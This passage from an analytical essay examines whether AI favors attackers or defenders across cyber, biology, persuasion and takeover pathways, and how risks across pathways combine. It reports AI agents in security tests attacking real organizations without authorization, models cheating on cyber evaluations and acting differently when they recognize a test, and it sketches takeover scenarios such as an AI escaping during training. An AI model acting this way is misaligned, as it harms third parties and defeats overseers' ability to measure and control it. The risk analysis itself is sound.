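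The researchers then let debaters practice against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, but this reduced the AI's lead only slightly. The lead disappeared when they made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Much of AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver quickly.

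In another experiment, people talked to AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, more than three times the fundraisers' seven pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A propagandist who wanted lasting influence might therefore have to reach people repeatedly, which would give platforms more chances to intervene.

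The experiments compare AI with people, but each conversation had only one persuader. In a political dispute, both sides could use AI. If two equally persuasive systems spoke to the same voter, their effects might cancel out, or the first to speak might have a lasting advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs and others in which it talked people out of them.

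Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up, which suggests that dishonest persuaders have an advantage. An attacker can skip the fact-checking that a health agency must do to keep the public's trust. It is uncertain how much this matters outside an experiment, because the participants had agreed to take part and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people's attention.

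### Attacks and accidents in 2026

Real attacks involve real defenders, but they can still leave the balance between offense and defense unclear. In May 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, Google reported the first case in which hackers had used AI to discover and exploit a zero-day. The flaw would have let them get around two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many services require at login. The case shows that AI can help real attackers with work that once took rare skill, but not how much the hackers spent, how often they had failed, or whether defenders with the same tools would have found the flaw first.

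Evidence from the whole software industry is harder to interpret. The record patching without a matching rise in attacks that Martin reported in September could mean that defenders were ahead, that attackers needed more time to adopt the new tools, or that some successful attacks went unnoticed. The number of patches doesn't show which explanation is right, because more patches may mean that fewer flaws remain or that AI has made more flaws discoverable.

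Attackers may also lack a reason to act. State hackers, for example, may already be inside critical infrastructure but holding back. A year with few attacks would then reflect their restraint rather than the strength of the defenses. Attackers can have a large advantage that goes unseen because they have little desire to use it, and if that suddenly changed, many attacks could follow without any change in technology.

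Some of the year's incidents did not require a human to intend an attack. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases, they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

In an incident at AISI, agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. In September, it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

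These cases matter for the takeover pathway because they show AI agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. They are weaker evidence about the offense-defense balance. Investigators learn more about agents that get into a company's systems than about those that try and fail, so nobody knows the success rate. A break-in that used an exposed password also shows little about whether agents could get into a well-protected target. A takeover would require more than a break-in, because the AI system would have to keep its power after people noticed and tried to stop it.

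### Why the results have no common scale

The main experiments differ in the models they used, the presence of an opponent and the unit of the result:

| Experiment | Models | Was there an opponent? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber ranges | Leading models of early 2026 | No | Complete runs out of ten |
| Balassone and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025 | Yes | Share of machines entered or repaired |
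| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026 | In some runs | Planted data or machines captured |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | No | Share of novices who finished |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Points of opinion, pence donated |

The ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's would provide a common unit, but these results are not enough to calculate it. In a test without a defender, the defender's spending is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Where the defender stopped every attack, the experiment shows that the attacker spent too little, but not how much would have been enough. The simulated dogfights between an AI system and an F-16 pilot compared flying skill and did not measure the cost of attacking or protecting a city.

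Test results also become outdated as models improve. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so a 2025 result about cyberattack is a poor guide to late 2026. No one can use that rate to update the biology trial, because progress on computer tasks may not translate into skill at a laboratory bench. Comparing an old biology result with a new cyberattack result could make cyberattack look more dangerous simply because its test is more recent.

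Errors in the tests also make the two sides harder to compare. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' runs, the agent appeared to capture 19 pieces of planted data, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. Tight limits on computing make a model look less capable than it is. A model may also look less capable if it recognizes a test and behaves differently, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

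Researchers could measure the offense-defense balance directly in a simulated network by running the same attack with several budgets for each side. They would count outages as losses for the defender and record how large a budget the attacker needed for a given chance of success. With three budgets per side and ten runs of each combination, this would take 90 runs. In biology, researchers cannot release a dangerous pathogen to see how a country copes, so they would have to test filters, respirators and vaccine production separately and estimate how these would work together.

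## Whether one undefended pathway is enough

Even if researchers could measure the offense-defense balance for every pathway, someone would still have to decide what the results mean together. Suppose defenders are ahead in cyberattack, autonomous weapons and persuasion but far behind in engineered pandemics. An optimist would point out that defenders lead in three of the four areas, while a pessimist would reply that those leads matter little if a single pandemic could be catastrophic.

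### The single-domain argument

Some writers on AI takeover support the pessimist with what they call the single domain theorem, which holds that the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and winning there is enough for takeover. They present it as a limit on the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect layers of defense cover each other's holes. Layers help only if the attack has to pass through them. The Irish Republican Army made a similar point in 1984, after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, when it said that it had to be lucky only once while its targets would have to be lucky always.

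Extended from takeover to any catastrophe, the argument has four premises:

- Success in some pathway is enough to cause a catastrophe.
- Attackers can succeed in that pathway.
- Someone who is able to succeed will try.
- No defense elsewhere interrupts the attempt.

If all four premises are true, a catastrophe follows however strong the defenses are in other pathways. This is trivial, because the premises together already describe a successful catastrophic attack. Calling it a theorem makes it sound stronger than it is, since each premise is a claim about the world that people can dispute.

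The main objection to the claim that one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe is that societies recover. The WannaCry cyberattack disrupted British hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million, but the service survived. Saboteurs who stop a country's payments for a week have achieved their goal, but they haven't caused a catastrophe if the banks can restore their records. Backups, food reserves and spare transformers can therefore prevent a catastrophe even when they don't stop the attack. The objection is weaker for a pandemic, because deaths are irreversible, and it fails for a permanent takeover, which by definition rules out recovery.

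The premise that attackers can succeed leaves out how often and for how long. It is true whether an attack works once in a thousand attempts or every time. It may also be true this year and false in three years, if defenders use the adaptation period well.

One objection to the premise that someone will try is that few people want mass death and states fear retaliation. This protection weakens as more people become able to attack. If 1,000 groups could carry out an attack and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying it in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is about 10%. If AI raised the number of capable groups to 10,000, the chance would be 63%, assuming the new groups were as likely to try as the old ones. Deterrence may also fail against an AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon, because such a system would lose little by trying.

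Attacks in different pathways often have to get past the same defenses. A group planning to release a pathogen has to recruit members, get help from an AI model despite its safeguards, buy supplies and avoid the police. An AI system attempting a takeover would probably need money, computers and human helpers, so a bank's fraud controls could hinder it. If defenders have a 30% chance of stopping an attack at each stage, a plan with eight stages succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 49% for a plan with two.

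People who argue that one undefended pathway is enough have short plans in mind. In their example, an AI system escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, and then threatens humanity. They don't say how capable the system would have to be. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many stages a real attack would have and whether an attacker who gets past one defense is likely to get past the rest.

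Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is only 24%, though that would still be alarmingly high for a catastrophe.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The argument becomes more useful when each pathway has a probability. Let p be the chance that a pathway ends in catastrophe within a stated period. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

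1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With five pathways at 2% each, the total risk is 9.6%, almost five times the risk from any one of them. The 2% has to cover the same period for all five, and the length of that period makes a large difference. If 2% were the risk per year, the total would be 9.6% after one year and about 64% after ten.

The total can be much lower if the pathways depend on each other. At the extreme, catastrophe would occur in all five pathways or in none, and the total would be 2%. For cases in between, suppose that catastrophe is possible only if AI progress outruns society's preparations. In the table, the chance of this bad scenario varies, but the average risk of each pathway is always 2%.

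| Chance that AI outruns preparations | Risk per pathway if it does | Average risk per pathway | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Some dependence is likely, because the same AI models are improving at hacking and biology, and a government that prepares badly for one threat may prepare badly for others. But the total falls far below 9.6% only when the dependence is strong. In the last row, the best protection would be to keep AI from advancing faster than society can prepare, since five separate defense programs would fail together.

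Pathways are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. If there are five independent pathways, four with a risk of 1% each and one with a risk of 30%, the total risk is 32.8%. Halving all four small risks reduces the total only to 31.4%, while halving the large one reduces it to 18.3%. A government would therefore do better to work on the large risk unless halving it cost about ten times as much as halving all four small ones.

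That advice depends on knowing which risk is large. If the 30% estimate should have been 3%, the total is 6.8%, and most of it comes from the four pathways that seemed unimportant. Small risks can also accumulate. A hundred independent pathways at 0.1% each give a total of 9.5%, so a list that leaves out many unlikely pathways can understate the danger.

To calculate any of these probabilities, someone who knew all five offense-defense balances would still have to estimate how many attackers there are, what they want, what they can spend and whether victims could recover.

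### Rules for combining balances

Some writers still want a systemic balance, which requires an aggregation rule for combining several judgments into one. In the example from The Course Correct, the geometric mean of Countryland's compound balances, 3:1 with Nationplace and 1:50 with Stateground, is about 1:4. The table shows that other simple rules give very different answers. Its last column adds three more conflicts at 3:1.

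| Rule | Balances of 3:1 and 1:50 | After adding three at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the worst balance | 1:50 | 1:50 |
| Geometric mean | 1:4 | 1.1:1 |
| Ordinary average, attacker's cost divided by defender's | 1.5:1 | 2.4:1 |
| Ordinary average, defender's cost divided by attacker's | 1:25 | 1:10 |

The ordinary average favors defense or offense depending on which way the ratio is written. Dividing the attacker's cost by the defender's gives 3 and 0.02, and the 3 dominates the average, which favors defense. Dividing the defender's cost by the attacker's gives about 0.33 and 50, and the 50 dominates, which favors offense. Since authors write the ratio both ways, two analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The geometric mean avoids this problem because inverting both ratios also inverts their mean, so the conclusion stays the same.

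Any average can also hide a dangerous conflict when safe ones are added to the list. In the last column, the geometric mean moves from 1:4 to slightly in favor of defense, although Countryland is as exposed to Stateground as before. Dividing a safe pathway into several can have the same effect. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that people can always split up a source of harm, for example by separating Monday's disinformation from Tuesday's. He thinks the division should be natural and useful, but reasonable people could still count the pathways differently. The chance of at least one catastrophe does not have this weakness, because dividing a pathway with a 30% risk into parts that together have a 30% risk leaves the total unchanged.

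Taking the worst balance also avoids the problem, and it comes closest to the single-domain argument. The Course Correct mentions a similar rule, under which people would worry as soon as any conflict passed some threshold of offense dominance, because a rogue AI could then exploit it. But the rule ignores the stakes, and the conflict with the worst balance might be a minor one, such as that between vandals and property owners.

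A worst-pathway rule works well for probabilities when one danger dominates. In the example with one risk of 30% and four of 1%, the worst pathway accounts for nearly all of the 32.8% total. When five pathways have a risk of 2% each, the worst one accounts for only about a fifth of the total. The rule's result would not change even if a government made four of them completely safe.

The essay also suggests weighting conflicts by their expected harm, which is the probability of each attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A 30% chance of a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people amounts to 3,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million amounts to one million, so the pandemic would count more than 300 times as much. This rule deals with the vandals, but it requires a probability and a measure of harm for every pathway. Deaths in a pandemic are hard to compare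 with people's lasting loss of control over their own affairs. If someone assigns an enormous harm to human extinction, even a tiny probability of it will outweigh everything else.

The pathway where defense is weakest relative to offense matters most when a capable attacker can choose among all the pathways. Expected harm is a better guide for dividing a budget among threats from many unrelated attackers. An average of the balance across pathways is the hardest measure to justify for catastrophic risks, because a strong defense against one kind of attack does not undo a catastrophe caused by another.

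### What weakest-link models add

Economists have studied similar aggregation rules since Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which examined how much protection a community gets from its members' separate efforts. The level of protection may be the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with city walls. Under the sum rule, all the builders' work adds to the strength of one wall. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall's height varies and attackers climb over the lowest part. Under the best-shot rule, a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

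All three rules can apply to defenses against AI-enabled attacks. Each additional building with clean air slows an outbreak a little more, so the efforts roughly add up. One excellent vaccine may be enough, whatever other laboratories achieve. A network that an intruder can enter through any member is only as safe as its most careless member. Separate pathways follow the weakest-link rule to the extent that an attacker can choose freely among them and needs only one.

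Hirshleifer found that people tend to underspend on shared protection less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a person who neglects their section of a dike floods their own house too. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

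Varian's results are less reassuring for large groups. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends on whoever gains least from it relative to the burden of effort, and nobody benefits from being more careful than that person. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome. If each operator independently has a 10% chance of neglecting security, a network that needs all its operators to be careful has a 90% chance of being safe with one operator and a 35% chance with ten. Varian also found that making members pay for the damage after a failure does not generally produce the best level of effort. A court would have to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

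These models mostly concern cooperation among defenders. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, add an attacker who needs to win on only one front while the defender must hold all of them. They find that this puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage. With enough fronts, the defender can expect no net gain from the contest, even with an advantage on each front.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the formulas. On each front, the attacker spends a and the defender spends d, and the attacker wins with probability a / (a + d). This is a simple contest success function. Let V_D be what the defender gains by holding all n fronts, and V_A what the attacker gains by winning at least one. When each side makes its best response to the other, the defender holds each front with probability V_D / (V_A + V_D). The chance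 of holding all of them is:

(V_D / (V_A + V_D))ⁿ

This applies as long as V_D is at least (n − 1) × V_A. If V_D is smaller, the defender gains nothing on average and sometimes gives up without spending anything. The table uses these formulas for a defender who values success at 200 and an attacker who values it at 40.

| Number of fronts | Chance that all hold | Defender's total spending | Defender's expected net gain |
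|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 28 | 139 |
| 2 | 69% | 46 | 93 |
| 4 | 48% | 64 | 32 |
| 6 | 33% | 67 | 0 |

The defender spends five times as much as the attacker on each of four fronts and is the favorite on every one, but the attacker still wins overall slightly more than half the time.

Whether this result applies to AI depends on how much each side has at stake. If the defender values success at 2,000, it has a 91% chance of holding five fronts and spends less than a tenth of what it stands to lose. A criminal gang's possible profit may be far smaller than the harm to society, so society can afford to outspend it. A group that wants to end civilization, or an AI system that seeks to stay in power, may want success as much as people want to prevent it. If the stakes were equal, a defender with more than two fronts would expect no net gain.

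The model also assumes that luck plays a large part on every front. Kovenock and Roberson analyze a related contest over several networks of targets, in which the attacker needs only one network, like the attacker who needs only one pathway in the single-domain argument. In the version that Kovenock and colleagues tested, whoever commits more to a target is certain to win it. The attacker then does best to strike at most one target, chosen at random, while the defender does best to protect either all targets or none. With four targets and the stakes in the table, the attacker should not attack at all a fifth of the time, so strong defenses can deter attacks as well as defeat them.

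Kovenock and colleagues tried both versions with 96 students at Purdue University, who played for money as attackers and defenders of four targets. The defender's prize was 200 tokens, and the attacker's was 40 or 80. Attackers won more often when their prize was larger, as the models predict. In the version with more luck, attackers should have spread their tokens over all four targets, but more than half of the time they attacked one target or none. Concentrating on one target seems to have earned them less, although the difference largely disappeared when the analysis included players who had spent far too much.

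Kovenock and colleagues argue from the experiment that terrorist attacks may be rare because the two sides have different goals, rather than because terrorists lack resources, as people often assume. An attacker who needs one success has little reason to strike everywhere. If they are right, a lack of attacks on several pathways does not show that each is well defended. But an experiment with students playing for tokens is weak evidence about attackers who seek mass death. All the targets in the game were also equally valuable, and no defense protected more than one of them.

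### Displacement

Real pathways differ in difficulty, and an attacker can choose the easiest. Displacement occurs when an attacker moves to another pathway because the first has become harder. Suppose three pathways would take 10, 12 and 50 units of effort, and any of them would serve the attacker's purpose. If defenders raise the effort needed for the easiest from 10 to 40, the attacker switches to the pathway that takes 12. The attacker then needs only two more units of effort, although the defenders made the original pathway 30 units harder.

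The defenders could have done better by dividing their effort. If adding a unit of difficulty takes the same effort on any pathway, adding 16 units to the first and 14 to the second would have raised both to 26. Further work should keep these two level until both reach 50, and the third pathway needs attention only after that. This approach requires defenders to know how difficult every pathway is, which they rarely do.

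Displacement also creates conflict among defenders. *Defense against an opportunistic challenger* (2014) models a challenger who observes the defenses of two rivals and then chooses which to attack. Because the challenger goes after the weaker one, each rival has a reason to stay just ahead of the other, and this competition uses up much of the value they are protecting. They can expect to do better by forming a protective alliance. Two countries that compete to be the harder target for the same criminals face a similar choice, as do two agencies that handle different threats for the same government.

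Many attackers cannot switch pathways as easily as these models assume. Skilled hackers may know nothing about biology, and extortionists have little use for a pandemic. A group with 11 units of resources could have used the pathway that required 10 but cannot use the one that requires 12, so even the small increase stops it. Some attackers will also misjudge the defenses and choose a pathway that is harder than it looks. Defenders can encourage such mistakes by keeping the strength of their defenses secret.

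AI could make it easier for attackers to switch pathways by giving one group usable advice in several fields. The attackers who rely most on AI would then be the most likely to switch when one pathway is defended, especially a capable AI system acting for itself. Defending a pathway can be worthwhile even if every attacker switches, as long as they switch to a less harmful one. For example, if a government made it so difficult to cause a pandemic that terrorists attacked power stations instead, it would still have prevented the worse disaster.

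### Defenses that weaken or support each other

A defense can also directly change the balance in another pathway. Countryland's wall, for example, makes a biological attack safer for Stateground. The Course Correct essay notes that the wall might be an excellent idea for 99% of Countryland's possible conflicts and still be a mistake if the remaining 1% destroys the country. It suggests that Countryland could ally with Stateground, or spend more on protection against disease and accept some danger from Nationplace. The wall also wouldn't create this problem if it still let many people through.

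The wall is an invented example, but the mechanism is plausible. A state that had immunized its own population against a dangerous pathogen would have one less reason to refrain from using it. This might alarm its neighbors even if the state only wanted to protect itself, as in Jervis's security dilemma. The state could reduce their fear by sharing the vaccine with them.

Some defenses depend on others. Ventilation systems need electricity, and vaccine factories need working computers and transport. A successful cyberattack on the power grid could therefore weaken the defense against a pandemic, even if the attack itself were not catastrophic. One measure can also help defend against several pathways. Better monitoring of computer networks might reveal both human intruders and an AI system trying to copy itself.

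Links between pathways are a problem for every rule for combining their offense-defense balances. The rules treat the balances as fixed, but a new defense may change several at once. To judge whether that defense makes a country safer overall, an analyst has to estimate the balance in each affected pathway again.

### Several harms at once

The single-domain argument depends on one pathway being sufficient for catastrophe. Bales instead examines the possibility that AI could cause several harms that combine into a catastrophe, although none would cause one alone. He calls this a polycrisis. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. He defines a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a higher threshold than harm to one country.

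Bales starts from fairly cautious assumptions: at first, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to respond, and no AI agents pursue limitless goals. In his model, AI then causes several distinct harms, which interact to make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result causes or amounts to a catastrophe. He argues that this is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely.

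The claim about interaction rests mainly on society's ability to respond. Bales describes four ways in which AI could weaken it:

- Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract, so that people who feel excluded support those who want to overthrow the existing elite.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions. COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and a long series of disasters can make people give up.
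- Rich and powerful people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and then have little reason to solve the problems of everyone else.
- Disinformation could make people both believe false claims and distrust true ones, so that they no longer agree on what needs fixing.

Some of these effects could reinforce each other. Disinformation might damage the economy, for example, and the resulting unemployment might make people more receptive to disinformation.

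The formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe leaves out catastrophes caused by a combination of crises. Suppose each of five pathways has a 10% chance per year of producing a serious crisis, and society can survive any one crisis but not two in the same year. No pathway can cause a catastrophe alone, so each has a catastrophe risk of zero and the formula gives a total of zero. But if the crises are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year, and therefore of a catastrophe, is about 8%.

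Dependence between pathways reduced the chance that at least one of the five would be catastrophic, but it can increase the chance that several crises arrive together. If one year in five is dangerous, with a 50% chance of a crisis in each pathway, and the other years are safe, each pathway still has an average risk of 10% a year. The chance of two or more crises in the same year is then about 16%, twice what it would be if the pathways were independent.

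Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside because he is asking how things could go badly wrong. His argument therefore shows how interactions could make things much worse, but not that they would on balance. The damage would also have to outlast society's efforts to repair it. The British health service, for example, struggled during the pandemic but did not collapse.

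Bales sees three ways a polycrisis could become a lasting catastrophe. A few governments or companies could gain so much power that nobody could take it back. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that they could no longer steer society, much like the gradual dependence Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A crisis could also make a deliberate AI takeover easier. Common reasons to doubt a takeover are that AI may not become capable enough to defeat humanity and that people would unite to stop it. Both reasons are weaker when institutions are overloaded, people cannot agree on the facts and AI systems already control much of the economy. A takeover would then require less capability and be less likely to fail, so even an AI system with a moderate tendency to seek power might attempt one.

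## Threats with no track record

Any rule for combining pathways can cover only the pathways that someone has thought of. An analyst who had assessed every known weapon in the summer of 1933 would have missed nuclear weapons, the most destructive of the century. That September, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" in a speech. Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs.

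Advanced AI could make such omissions more common by speeding up the invention of weapons. It could also speed up the invention of defenses, so faster research alone does not show which side would gain.

### How the evidence thins out

Samuel Martin's report *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the research organization Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts eight weapons technologies that AI could enhance into near-term, intermediate and long-term risks. The last column gives the main kinds of evidence about each group.

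| Group | Technologies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Bioweapons, cyberattacks | Past attacks, laboratory trials, tests of AI systems |
| Intermediate | Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and control, accelerated weapons research | Early military use, simulations, false alarms in older warning systems |
| Long-term | Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons, orbital weapons | Physical theory, design studies, comparison with existing weapons |

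People who disagree about cyberattacks can at least argue over test results. Nobody has built a nanoweapon (a weapon made of machines not much larger than molecules) or a defense against one, so both costs in a ratio of attack cost to defense cost would be guesses.

Unlike the other seven entries, accelerated weapons research could add new threats to the list. If AI compressed twenty years of military research into five, some weapons now expected only in the long term would arrive much sooner, and so might weapons that nobody has named yet.

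Samuel Martin scores scenarios from 1 to 10 for how likely they are and how likely they would be to cause an existential catastrophe. He says the scores rest on intuition. He considers war the biggest threat, partly because it has clear routes to mass destruction, and rates the gradual decay of society as less severe, partly because it has no obvious path to catastrophe. Dangers that are easy to describe get higher scores under this method. Atomic war would have scored low in early 1933, when nobody could have explained how to start a chain reaction.

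Samuel Martin's report draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated the probability of five AI catastrophe scenarios and of an "other" category. The median estimate for "other" was 20%, and the researchers' median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7. Some of them described what they meant by "other", such as failures between automated systems and a slow erosion of human values, and Martin used their answers to add new categories to his list. The same researchers would probably still have given "other" some probability if he had shown them the longer list.

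### The argument from history

An optimist can reply that people have always faced unknown inventions and that attackers have rarely gained a lasting advantage from them. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. Hackers have not overwhelmed every network in that time, nor have defenders stopped hacking altogether, though either might have seemed likely in advance. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of world population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it would differ from these technologies.

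He suggests that the balance is stable because attackers must also defend. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that helps only with attack doesn't give anyone everything they need.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that greater threats create a stronger economic incentive to develop defenses. It compares fears about the balance to predictions in the early 2000s that civilization would collapse when oil ran short. Those predictions assumed rising prices but ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, and the Secret Service responded with an armored car and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective countermeasure that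 cost less than the carrier.

This explains how deaths could stay level, but not why the offense-defense balance would stay level too. Suppose an attacker and a defender each spend $10,000, and then a new $10,000 weapon forces the defender to spend $10 million to stay as safe as before. Deaths don't rise, but the cost ratio has moved from 1:1 to 1:1,000 in favor of offense. The mechanism also requires an affordable countermeasure and enough time to install it. A navy can protect its other carriers after losing one, but nobody would be left to install a countermeasure after a first attack that killed everyone.

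O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, also argues that war deaths don't measure the balance. Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when offense has the advantage and longer wars when defense has it, and either could raise the death toll. Trench warfare in the First World War favored defenders and still killed millions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the historical record shows the opposite of the usual view of how changes in military technology and organization affect war. If so, even the frequency of war is a poor guide to which side had the advantage.

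O'Keefe suggests that changes in territory might be a better measure, because some theorists expect fewer and larger states when conquest is easy. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. He is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. This is weak evidence of a long-run advantage for conquerors, but better roads and administration could also explain why large states last.

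His objection about temporary advantages is more serious. A people that loses everything during a brief period of offense dominance is no better off if its conqueror later becomes vulnerable too. Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend may not apply to an AI system. A weapon that made the air unbreathable would threaten every human but pose little danger to a machine that no longer needed people to maintain it.

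O'Keefe also infers an upward trend in the deadliest wars from Tabarrok's graph. Conflicts that killed more than 100 per 100,000 of the world's people appear only after 1600, and then several times per century. A reader replied that wars may have become more global. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population but barely affected the world total, because most other countries were not involved. That explanation isn't reassuring either, because a war that strikes many countries at once leaves fewer of them able to help the rest recover.

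Even a perfectly stable death rate would be weak evidence about the risk of a loss from which nobody recovers. If every year since 1400 had brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that killed everyone, the chance of reaching 2013 without such a war would have been about 54%, and in that case the graph would look as it does now. Yet the expected toll would have been 100 deaths per 100,000 people every year, a level that only the worst wars on record have exceeded. The real risk was surely lower for most of that period, because nobody had weapons that could kill everyone. That also makes most of the period weak evidence about a world in which someone has such weapons.

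### A single bad invention

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

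In its exact form, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate.
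- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.

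Bostrom's main example is Szilard's discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough to make one. Governments could have tried to ban physics and confiscate glass, but the secret would have leaked, and a few people in every large population would have used it. He argues that people avoided this only because bombs turned out to be hard to make.

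The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

He describes four types of vulnerability:

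- Type-1 is mass destruction that has become too easy for individuals or small groups.
- Type-2a is a strong incentive for powerful states to cause mass destruction, for example because whoever strikes first survives.
- Type-2b is an incentive for huge numbers of people to do slight harm that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- Type-0 is a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident.

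Type-0 and Type-2b vulnerabilities involve no attacker, so a study of offense and defense would miss them even if it covered every possible weapon. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how experts can miss a hidden danger. They expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test, scientists had also calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and they got that calculation right.

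Tabarrok and Bostrom could both be correct, because Tabarrok's evidence concerns the usual effect of a new technology and Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one exception. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't specify a date, so it is compatible with any number of safe years.

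The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that unknown technologies must favor offense, since nobody can prepare a defense against a weapon nobody can predict. It gives no evidence for this. Future defenses are unknown too, and an attacker also has to invent the weapon and make it work. The argument is more convincing if an AI system far more capable than people develops a weapon in secret, because then only the attacker knows about it.

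### What survival can prove

Tabarrok finds the absence of a catastrophe reassuring, while Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky. Survival may not show which of them is right, because nobody would be alive to record a failure. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the historical record will therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers.

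In one example, each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A period then has a 50% chance of passing quietly and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors would find eruptions in only 5 of every 55 past periods, or one in eleven, while the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

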